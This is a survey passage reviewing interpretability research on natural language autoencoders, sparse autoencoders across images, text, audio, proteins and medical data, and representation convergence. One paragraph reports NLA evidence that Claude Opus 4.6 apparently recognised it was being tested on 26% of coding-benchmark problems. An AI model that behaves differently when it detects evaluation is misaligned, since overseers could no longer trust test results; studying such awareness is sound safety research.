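Explanations often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. One explanation of the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly give the subject but name a source that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The team therefore reads NLA output for recurring themes and checks important findings by other means.

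The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though they had some reason to expect it to fall, since deleting a true claim from an explanation tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models and found that as reconstruction improved, unsupported claims became more common but the explanations also became more informative. A separate language model that read only the explanation got better at questions that depend on details, such as whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent one to Alice.

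An explanation can be false and still informative. In one example, the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives three wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of the three are spelled somewhat like "Grizzell", which may help the reconstructor.

In summer 2026, Zhang and Turner tested the role of the warm start. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and altered the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. In one run, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Joint training removed this sentence from all explanations within 100 iterations, presumably because a sentence that never changes doesn't help distinguish one activation from another.

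In another run, the researchers asked Claude to make only false statements related to the text. Joint training barely corrected these, and the share of claims that fit the text rose from 0.08% to 0.7%. With ordinary summaries, that share fell from 21% to 7.6%. Yet the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well.

The table compares these results with the shares of supported claims that Lek and colleagues measured in Anthropic's released NLAs, and with figures for Opus 4.6 that Zhang and Turner quote from the original study.

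| Target model | Warm start | FVE | Claims that fit the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary | 0.61 | 64% of themes, 28% of named entities, 24% of details |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B | Ordinary | 0.75–0.80 | 24% each |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 0.75–0.80 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (released by Anthropic) | Ordinary | 0.75–0.80 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Zhang and Turner) | Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
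| Qwen2.5-7B (Zhang and Turner) | False statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The three teams used different judges and scoring rules, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, the NLA for Opus 4.6 has the lowest FVE but probably makes the most accurate claims, and the NLA for the smallest model makes the least accurate ones. Results from Qwen2.5-7B may therefore understate how accurate NLAs are for larger models. Zhang and Turner also used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's recipe for Qwen2.5-7B. Neither model size nor the number of documents explains how two NLAs with the same target model and training data could have nearly equal FVE but a tenfold difference in plausibility.

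Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons. Even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and that word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA they trained only on the part of each summary about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the topic in ways the reconstructor could learn to use.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

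Anthropic's announcement states that "we consider an explanation to be good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this standard measures the wrong thing, because a text can distinguish an activation from others well enough to reconstruct it without correctly describing what the activation does.

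They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first is that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new wording happened to shift the reconstruction.

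Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their prediction of this change would probably have failed if the Texas feature had not played the role they attributed to it.

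Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words in the rhyme experiment, which was also an intervention, led to activations with real effects on the output. But the evidence for those effects came from steering the model and watching what it wrote, not from the reconstruction score, so the experiment does not answer the objection. They also think the results on deleted claims fit their view. Deleting false claims related to the text affected the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning rather than to truth. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment does not show how the reconstructor treats claims about the model's aims.

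Their argument is strongest where no independent test is available. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations showed signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, against less than 1% of ordinary conversations. This rate also rose and fell as expected when researchers steered the model towards or away from such awareness, or made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only tracks artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The experiments are good evidence that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't establish that it is a belief about being tested.

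The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should describe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, whether or not it describes the model's later computation. Šekrst and Geld require an explanation to correctly describe the activation's role in producing the output. An NLA could meet the first standard and fail the second, and a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that it meets either.

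Denamganaï compared how well a reader could match an explanation to its activation with how well they could detect a false claim in it. He used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader, with the advantage that it can compare each text with the true activation. It ranked the correct explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the explanation with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the result is consistent with either chance or a moderate ability to detect the error. The test also treated the NLA's own explanation as true, although many claims in such explanations are already false. Replacing one false claim with another would push the result towards 50%.

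### What a small model knows but cannot report

Identifying an activation is already valuable if the explanation reveals something that the target model can't state when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, another small open model. Mossing also worked on the original method. The model had to guess the age group of a blog's author, when a piece of prose was written, or the native language of a person writing in English. It saw either the text itself or NLA explanations of its own activations at several random points in the text. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it guessed more accurately from the explanations than from the text.

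The activations therefore contained information that the model could not easily use in an answer. This advantage may disappear in stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both read the text. The questions are also about the writer of the text, so answering them correctly doesn't require a correct account of how the model reaches its outputs.

Another of their tests comes closer to that, by asking a judge to infer why the model made an error. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. The judge then tried to infer the cause from the NLA's explanation of the activation at the mark. The judge's scores rose during the first 100 training iterations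 but not afterwards, and none of the researchers' changes to the method clearly helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

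With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but after early gains the explanations became less informative about when a text was written and how the model had solved a maths problem.

### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues show that an explanation can give true information about an activation without lowering the squared error. If the activations and the reconstructor's estimates must all have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the mean of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but the mean is still zero and the lowest error is still 2, so training doesn't reward the verbaliser for this explanation.

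Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and rewards explanations that help to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the explanation "north or south" is now enough for the reconstructor to choose north. In three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in informativeness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims. It can still reward a false claim if that claim helps to remove the noise.

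Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded truth directly. For the last 50 iterations of training, a language model checked each explanation against the source text and likely continuations, and adjusted the reward for true and false claims. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm to most other results. When they applied the same supervision throughout training, false claims also became rarer, but mainly because the explanations grew vague. For a notice about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the supervised one wrote of a "likely university setting".

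## Do images and text share features?

There are three separate claims about what images and text have in common:

- One method, such as the SAE, works on both modalities (types of data).
- One model uses the same feature for both, such as a single direction for photographs of dogs and the word "dog".
- Separately trained models, one for images and one for text, arrive at matching features.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The SAE equations apply to any list of activations, so an SAE can find readable features in an image classifier and a language model even if the two networks have nothing in common. A model trained to match pictures with captions may use the same direction for both because its training rewards this, while models trained separately have no such reward.

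### From CLIP's neurons to Claude's features

Early evidence that images and text share features within one model came from CLIP. Its image network and text network are trained to produce similar output vectors, called embeddings, for a picture and its caption. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described units that respond to a person or character in photographs, drawings and pictures of the written name. One responds to images of Spider-Man and of the word "spider". The paper compared these units to neurons that Quiroga and colleagues had found in the human brain in 2005.

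The words in these experiments were shown as images, because the units belong to CLIP's image network, which never receives text tokens. That network had learned to recognise written words well enough that a label on an object could make CLIP misclassify it. The experiments show that a single network links a written word to the thing it names, but not that CLIP's image and text networks share a feature.

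*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) came closer to testing whether images and text share features. It gave image input to a language model trained only on text. Some neurons responded to specific image content and made related words more likely as the next token. But images must first be converted into a form the model can process, and a trained converter may do part of the matching between images and words.

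In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first released by Anthropic in 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that also accepts images. The SAEs were trained only on text, yet Anthropic reported that some features responded to pictures of an entity as well as to its name in many languages. Because the SAEs were never fitted to image activations, they could not have created this overlap. This is good evidence that the model uses some directions for both text and images, though examples don't show how many.

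The overlap may also be limited to strong activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most inputs that activate this feature have nothing to do with the bridge. The images and texts that activate a feature most strongly could therefore match while those that activate it weakly differ.

### SAEs on CLIP's image network

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP's image network and introduced the monosemanticity score that Chiaburu and colleagues later used. As explained earlier, the formula keeps rarely active features close to zero. But the published scores reach 1.00, and the researchers describe the score as a weighted average, so they probably divided by the total weight of the image pairs instead of the number of pairs.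 A pair's weight is the product of the feature's activations on the two images. With this division, a feature that is fully active on only two of 100 images would score 0.9 instead of 0.0002 if the similarity between those two images were 0.9.

The best of CLIP's original units scored 0.01. In SAEs with as many features as the layer had units, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the SAE design. With 64 times as many features, the best feature always scored 1.00. The best score is a poor guide to the other features, because a larger SAE has more chances to include a feature that is active on only a few near-identical photographs. A more informative result is that in the last layer, about 90% of the features in an SAE of equal size scored higher than the original units.

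To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed 71 people pairs of image sets, with each set containing the 16 photographs that most activated one feature. Participants chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three answers agreed with the score on 79.0% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score tracks visual resemblance well, but the study did not test whether people could predict a feature's response to a new image.

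The researchers also steered LLaVA, a language model that receives its visual input from CLIP. They gave it a blank white image, amplified a "pencil" feature in the image network and asked for a love poem. LLaVA wrote about pencils. In a larger test, they amplified 1,000 features one at a time and had LLaVA describe the white image in one word each time. The average similarity between the word and the feature's top photographs rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, mismatched pairs of photographs and category names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283.

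LLaVA can evidently use directions that an SAE finds in the image network. But LLaVA was trained to translate CLIP's output into words, so the word "pencil" doesn't necessarily have the same direction as a picture of one. Pach and colleagues trained the SAEs only on images and left text to later work.

### One concept with two directions

*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions that represent concepts in images and in text, in CLIP and three similar models. Following the linear representation hypothesis, it treats the embeddings of a picture and its caption as weighted sums of concept directions. Each concept has the same weight in both sums, but concept *i* has the direction φᵢ in images and ψᵢ in text. Cross-modal feature heterogeneity means that φᵢ and ψᵢ differ for at least one concept.

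To measure this, they trained one SAE on a model's image embeddings and another on its text embeddings. They then ran both on captioned pictures and calculated how strongly each image feature's activity correlated with each text feature's. A high correlation suggests that the two features represent the same concept. They also computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between the two features' directions.

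Features that were active together tended to have closer directions, but even for pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, the distances centred above zero in all four models. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees.

Some of this distance may not come from the model. Two features can be active together without representing the same concept, as when an image feature responds to the grass of a baseball field and a text feature responds to the word "baseball". SAEs also vary from one training run to the next, even on the same data.

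Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. In models like CLIP, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, which is called the modality gap. They argue that if every concept had the same direction in both modalities, a picture and its caption would have identical embeddings, so any gap implies that some directions differ. This argument is weaker evidence than the measured distances because it assumes that both embeddings contain the same concepts at the same strengths. A caption that says only "a dog" for a photograph of a dog on grass breaks that assumption. If "dog" and "grass" are perpendicular and equally strong, the two embeddings are 45 degrees apart even when "dog" has the same direction in both modalities.

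### When "dog" gets two dictionary entries

An SAE trained on both modalities can store such a concept as two separate entries or one shared entry. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) in images and (0.5, 0.87) in text, 60 degrees apart, and the SAE uses only its strongest entry for each input, as Lee and colleagues assume. With one entry for each direction, it reconstructs both inputs perfectly. The best shared entry is halfway between them, at (0.87, 0.5). Each input then has a strength of 0.87 along that entry and a squared error of 1 − 0.87², or about 0.25.

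If one SAE entry represents both the picture and the word, the squared error for each input is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between their directions. This error is zero only when the directions coincide. Otherwise, if the SAE has spare entries, the training objective favours using two, so the picture and the word activate different entries. Papadimitriou and colleagues observed this effect, called modality split, in 2025.

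If the SAE has fewer entries than there are directions, it merges the directions that are closest together, whatever they mean. Suppose it has two entries for three directions: "dog" in images, "dog" in text, and "wolf" in images. The "wolf" direction is 30 degrees from "dog" in images and 90 degrees from "dog" in text. Merging the two "dog" directions adds a total error of 0.5, but merging the two image directions adds only 0.13. The SAE would therefore have one entry for pictures of both animals and another for the word "dog".

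Researchers can encourage the SAE to merge the right pair by rewarding it when a picture and its caption activate the same entry. One such method adds a reward of λ times the product of the two activations. In the dog example, the shared entry gives a product of 0.75 and a total error of 0.5, so training favours it once 0.75λ exceeds 0.5. The table shows how this threshold depends on the angle.

| Angle between the two directions | Squared error per input with one shared entry | λ above which one entry wins |
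|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 55° (the baseball features) | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Lee and colleagues propose training separate SAEs for images and text, then pairing their features to give the highest total correlation. They compared this method on CLIP with shared SAEs that had the same total number of parameters. The two tests used the SAEs' feature strengths to find the right caption for a picture and to classify ImageNet photographs.

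| Method | Reconstruction error (captioned pictures) | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE with the reward described above | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared SAE with a group-sparsity penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Separate SAEs found the right caption more than twice as often as the best alternative. Much of this advantage may come from the pairing step, since separate SAEs almost never found the right caption without it. None of the shared SAEs in the comparison had this step, although their split entries could be paired in the same way. The plain shared SAE also reconstructed the embeddings almost as well as the separate ones, which would be expected if it already had two entries for many concepts.

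### One dictionary for patches and tokens

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) kept a single SAE for both modalities and tried to make its features more coherent. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model in which image patches and text tokens pass through the same layers. With an ordinary SAE, a feature for a park bench might also activate on the surrounding grass. If the same feature responds to text, its meaning there may also be harder to identify.

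The method first groups neighbouring patches that attend to one another, as a rough guide to which patches show the same thing. It then adds two penalties to the SAE's training, both of which apply only to image patches. One encourages different regions of the image to use different features, and the other encourages a feature to cover a whole region instead of scattered patches.

In layer 15, the average overlap (IoU) between a feature's active patches and a coherent region of the image rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The penalties directly encourage something close to this. The effect on text is more surprising because the penalties don't apply to text. Liao and colleagues report that monosemanticity scores rose for both modalities, by 2.37% on average. The share of features with consistent explanations in images and text rose by 4.3% in layer 5. Language models wrote these explanations and judged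 whether they agreed, so this result has the usual weaknesses of automatic labels.

These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. CLIP's image and text networks have separate weights and interact only at the output. Qwen's layers process both modalities with the same weights, which favours reusing directions across them. The consistency measure also examines one feature at a time, so it can't detect whether a second feature represents the same concept in text.

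### Do separately trained models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even across modalities, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To test this, researchers give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then check whether the two models arrange the items similarly.

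In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity scores rise with model size even when there is no real relationship. Wider layers produce more chance similarity for a fixed number of items. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best pair. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions many times and repeated the search for the best pair each time. If *s* is the real score and τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

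They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used global measure, compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its correlation with the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for a local measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, stayed near 0.85.

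Gröger and colleagues therefore propose refining the Platonic hypothesis into an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Some of the vision models were versions of CLIP, which learned from captions, so the models trained on images alone are a cleaner test of whether separate training leads to the same result.

Two models can place the same items near each other without sharing features. Both could place beagles near beagles and poodles near poodles, for example, while only one has a direction common to all dogs. If all the distances between items also matched, a rotation or reflection would turn one arrangement into the other, and each direction in one model would have a counterpart in the other. Even then, people might not be able to interpret a matching direction.

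*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that agreement is only local. It points out that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because the local measure used only which items are related, while the global ones also depended on numerical similarities. It instead connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. After the same correction, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

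However, this tree is less global than it sounds, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. That may be why its scores correlated so closely (0.968) with those of the local measure.

The evidence on distances is clearer. You et al. reduced the credit for a shared link when its length differed between the two models. At one setting, a 10% difference cut the credit to about 39%. The local score then fell to 39.2% of its original value and the tree score to 34.9%. Stricter settings lower the scores by design, but at both scales they also weakened the tendency for agreement to increase with model size.

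## Sound, molecules and medical data

Most people can judge at a glance whether a label fits a photograph of a dog or a sentence about coffee. Few can do the same with a page of blood results, and nobody can tell what a chain of amino acids does by looking at it. To explain a network that works on such data, researchers have to decide what to show the interpreter and what to check the explanation against. Both choices affect how many features seem to have an explanation.

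### Optimising a sound

Many audio networks receive sound as a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other, in which brightness shows strength. Gradient ascent can generate spectrograms as well as photographs, but some of the constraints that make photographs readable don't work for spectrograms. Slizovskaia, Gómez and Haro (2019), in *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features*, point out that many image methods are of limited use for spectrograms because the two axes represent different things. Moving a sound up in a spectrogram raises its pitch, whereas a dog is still a dog wherever it appears in a photograph. Random shifts along the frequency axis would therefore suppress a feature that responds to one pitch.

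A generated spectrogram is also awkward to listen to because it usually records the strength of each frequency but not its phase, which a program has to estimate. In *Listen to Interpret* (2022), researchers weakened a noisy recording of a rooster and ran 1,500 optimisation steps to activate a feature that an earlier method had learned. This added specific patterns to the spectrogram, which they then converted to sound to check whether listening to it was useful. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019) describes isolating such additions by taking the difference between the starting input and the optimised one.

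Optimising the waveform itself avoids the conversion. The method in *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification* (2022) starts from random numbers between −1 and 1 and clips any value that leaves this range. It runs five rounds of 100 steps and makes the waveform 1.8 times as long between rounds. The waveform grows from about a third of the network's normal input length to about three times that length.

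Waveforms are hard to interpret by eye, so *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (2017) optimised waveforms of 729 samples and plotted their frequency spectra instead. At 16,000 samples a second, such a clip lasts less than a twentieth of a second, too short to hear as much more than a click. Comparing the plots side by side showed how each layer's filters divide up the frequency range, but revealed little about what any one filter is for.

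### Captions in place of a listener

Top-activating recordings avoid these problems, but they take longer to review than photographs because a person has to play them one at a time. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) uses language models instead of a human listener. One model writes a caption for every clip, and another summarises what the captions of a unit's most activating clips have in common. The program then deletes any point that also appears in the summary for the least activating clips. For example, if no clip in the dataset contains noise, both summaries may mention clear sound, which reveals nothing about the unit.

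The program can also choose a label from a fixed list of concepts. It measures how similar each concept is to each caption and picks the concept whose similarities best follow the unit's activations. Wu and colleagues tested this on output units, whose correct labels are known. The networks sorted everyday sounds into 50 categories, so each had 50 output units to label.

| Network | Sounds classified correctly | Output units labelled correctly |
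|---|---|---|
| AST | 95.0% | 100% |
| BEATs, all layers trained on the categories | 89.75% | 76% |
| BEATs, only the last layer trained on them | 84.75% | 58% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the networks' own mistakes, since a misclassified clip gives the wrong unit a high activation. This may not be the whole reason, because classification accuracy fell by only 10 points from the first network to the last, while labelling accuracy fell by 42.

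Units inside a network have no correct labels against which to check a description. Wu and colleagues first asked crowdworkers to describe what a unit's top clips had in common, but the answers were not good enough, probably because the task is hard to do precisely. The researchers, who had also built the method, therefore rated the descriptions of 120 units in AST themselves, listening to five clips for each unit. The summaries averaged 3.49 out of 5, and the labels from a fixed list averaged 3.24.

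Ablation gave more independent evidence. For each sound category, the researchers removed the AST neurons whose summaries mentioned it, about 2,800 on average. The network's score fell by 10.7 for that category and by 6.8 for the others. Removing 3,000 random neurons lowered both by about 13.5. The summaries therefore carry some information about what the neurons do, although most of the drop was not specific to the category. In the version of BEATs with only its last layer trained on the categories, the difference almost disappeared (0.65 against 0.55).

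### Sparse autoencoders for speech and music

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 features on each layer of two speech networks, Whisper, which transcribes speech, and HuBERT, which learns from recordings by predicting masked segments. A feature may be active for only a fraction of a second, so there is often no complete sound to play. The researchers used two substitutes. First, they averaged the spectrograms of the moments when a feature is active, which helped them find one HuBERT feature that marks the start of speech and another that marks the end. Second, they joined the active fragments into two-second segments, had a model caption them and merged the captions into a label.

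The captions led to labels such as "ringing alarms" and "guitar playing", which the dataset's own annotations lacked. But the captioning model was trained mainly on music and general sounds, and it gave the label "a man is speaking" to a feature that responds to the syllable "ba". Testing the feature on near-misses, such as recordings of men saying other syllables, would expose this error.

Speech has a more precise ground truth, because a program can align a transcript with the recording and mark which phoneme, or basic speech sound, occurs at each moment. Aparin and colleagues labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the feature's active moments. In the last layer, at least one active feature had the right label 92% of the time in Whisper and 89% in HuBERT.

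This test is lenient because about 50 features are active at once. If 50 features were each randomly given one of 40 phoneme labels, at least one would be right 72% of the time. The real baseline is probably lower, since many features get no phoneme label, but the scores still overstate how accurate a single label is.

A feature is also hard to trust if it appears in only one training run. Aparin and colleagues report that more than half of the features recur when they retrain the SAE from a different random start. For HuBERT, however, more than half recur in only two of the five layers they list, and the share ranges from 7% in layer 1 to 70% in layer 10. At most 3% of features matched between HuBERT and Whisper.

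The team could use some features without naming them. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none, so the team trained a classifier to pick the 100 features most closely related to this error and steered against them. False detections fell by about 70%, while the share of words that Whisper got wrong in real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering strength raised that share to 98.4%.

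Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, studied Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, and changed how the program chooses example clips. The program scores each clip by multiplying a feature's average activation over the clip by the share of the clip in which the feature is active. If one of a clip's ten tokens has an activation of 30 and the rest have 0, the average is 3 and the share is 0.1, so the clip scores 0.3. A clip with an activation of 2 throughout scores 2 and ranks higher despite its lower average.

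To test the resulting names, they compared them with the categories in a collection of labelled sounds. They used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the program's names that match a real category, and recall is the share of categories that the program finds. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.60 with the new rule and 0.42 with average activation alone. The new rule favours long sounds, so a feature for a click or a door slam may get unsuitable examples.

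Experts listened to the clips for 50 of the names and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average. Names based on the network's raw activations, without an SAE, averaged 2.13. However, Faisal and colleagues had named only the 5,000 features whose example clips were most coherent, so the rating does not apply to other features. Each name was also based on only four clips, and the experts did not test the names on new clips.

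Measuring the sound directly avoids the need for captions. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that audio models cannot yet describe features as reliably as language models summarise text. Its method instead learns linear maps from SAE features to pitch, loudness and timbre. A program can compute these from any recording without a listener, but the method can't find a property that nobody has defined. This limitation may matter in music, since *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) reports that SAEs on music generators found both well-established musical concepts and regularities that still need investigation.

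### Testing protein features against a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues. Protein language models such as ESM-2 treat each residue as a token. On a three-dimensional model of the protein, a researcher can colour the residues where a feature is active, but recognising what they have in common takes specialist knowledge. Databases such as UniProt can supply some of this knowledge, since they record which residues form an active site or cross a cell membrane. Simon and Zou tested SAE features against such annotations in *InterPLM* (2024), an early study of protein language models. Researchers have since trained SAEs on Evo 2, a model of genomes, and can test those features against known genes and other marked stretches of DNA.

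*PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) applied Simon and Zou's test to Boltz-2, which predicts the structure of proteins together with the small molecules, or ligands, that bind to them. The test scales each feature to between 0 and 1, tries thresholds at intervals of 0.1 and treats every residue above the threshold as a prediction. For each annotation, it picks the best feature on one set of proteins and computes that feature's F1 score on another, to guard against chance matches among the 16,384 features.

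Boltz-2 also has an unusual structure. Besides a list of numbers for each token, it has one for every pair of tokens. A complex of 300 tokens has 90,000 pairs, so an ordinary SAE would produce far too many activations to inspect. PairSAE first compresses the table of pairs into a summary of how each token interacts with the others. From this summary and the token's own list, it computes one set of feature strengths hᵢ for token *i*. These have to rebuild the token's list and also the list for each pair:

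ẑᵢⱼ = R·hᵢ + C·hⱼ + b

R and C contain each feature's directions for the first and second token in a pair, and *b* is a constant.

This lets a researcher display every feature on single residues, but it loses information about which residues are paired. Suppose residue 1 is bonded to 2, and 3 to 4, and one number in the pair lists is 1 for bonded pairs and 0 for others. In the equation, the values for pairs (1,2) and (3,4) must have the same total as those for (1,4) and (3,2), because both totals contain the same terms. The true totals are 2 and 0, so the SAE's best approximation is 0.5 for all four pairs. A feature can then show that a residue is bonded, but not to which residue. UniProt's annotations of single residues would not reveal this loss.

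Migliorini and colleagues computed recall in two ways because a feature may fire on only part of the region it represents. If a feature fires on 4 of the 20 residues in a stretch that crosses the membrane, and nowhere else, its precision is 1 but its recall, counted by residue, is 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. If recall instead counts the complexes in which the feature finds the stretch, recall and F1 both rise to 1. The table shows the share of annotated concepts for which some feature reached an F1 of at least 0.5.

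| Source of features | Recall by token | Recall by complex |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons in ESM-2 | 0.8% | 19.7% |
| PairSAE, earlier layer of Boltz-2 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| PairSAE, last layer studied | 24.0% | 49.6% |

Some features matched closely, with one reaching a per-token F1 of 0.79 for disulfide bonds, which link two sulfur-containing residues. Another reached 0.93 for the active sites of proteases, enzymes that cut proteins. The comparison with ESM-2 is less informative because it involves a different network as well as a switch from neurons to SAE features.

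The percentages are of concepts in the database, not of PairSAE's features, so they don't show what share of the features has an explanation. A few hundred features could produce all the matches while the other 16,000 matched nothing.

### Features that match no annotation

A feature with no match may be noise from the SAE's training. It may also reveal an error or omission in the database, or a property biologists have not yet discovered. Omissions can also lower the scores of features that do match. If a feature is active on 100 residues, of which 60 are annotated with a property and another 30 have the property but lack the annotation, its measured precision is 0.6, but its true precision is 0.9.

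The database is little help with ligands, which have very few annotations. Migliorini and colleagues used PairSAE's features to predict Boltz-2's estimate of how tightly a ligand binds, and 291 features accounted for about 53% of the variation in that estimate. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the ligands. One was active in complexes with stronger predicted binding, but the researchers did not link it to a specific chemical concept. Its association with the estimate makes the feature unlikely to be pure noise, but doesn't show that it represents real chemistry, because Boltz-2's estimate may be wrong.

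Researchers need evidence from outside the original test to tell these possibilities apart. A second training run can help rule out noise, another database or an expert can reveal an omission, and confirming a new property would require an experiment. The clearest case that experts have checked comes from medical scans.

### Clinical features and radiology reports

Researchers have also tried optimisation on medical signals. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) describes how to generate recordings of electrical brain activity that activate a chosen neuron in the network, using the same penalties and random shifts used for images. The output is a set of voltage traces, which an expert still has to interpret.

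Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, used existing abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients at one hospital. A separate network turned each type of data into embeddings, and SAEs, one per network, produced 3,315 features from the reports, 343 from the scans and 627 from the laboratory results. The researchers labelled only the 397 features associated with at least one of 141 diagnoses in the following one to four years.

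For each of these features, a language model compared 20 examples that strongly activated it with 20 that did not, and wrote a one-sentence description. A form of detection scoring then tested the description on 40 new examples, half of which activated the feature, and the description passed if at least 75% of the answers were right. Guessing would almost never pass, but with only 40 examples, a description with a true accuracy of 70% would still pass about three times in ten.

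Of the features from radiology reports, 88.6% passed, compared with 52.5% of those from scans. The two figures measure different things, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that the image features are less coherent. The language model reads the text that activated a report feature, but for an image feature it reads only what a radiologist wrote about the scan. An image feature can therefore fail because it has no consistent meaning, or because radiologists don't usually write down what it represents.

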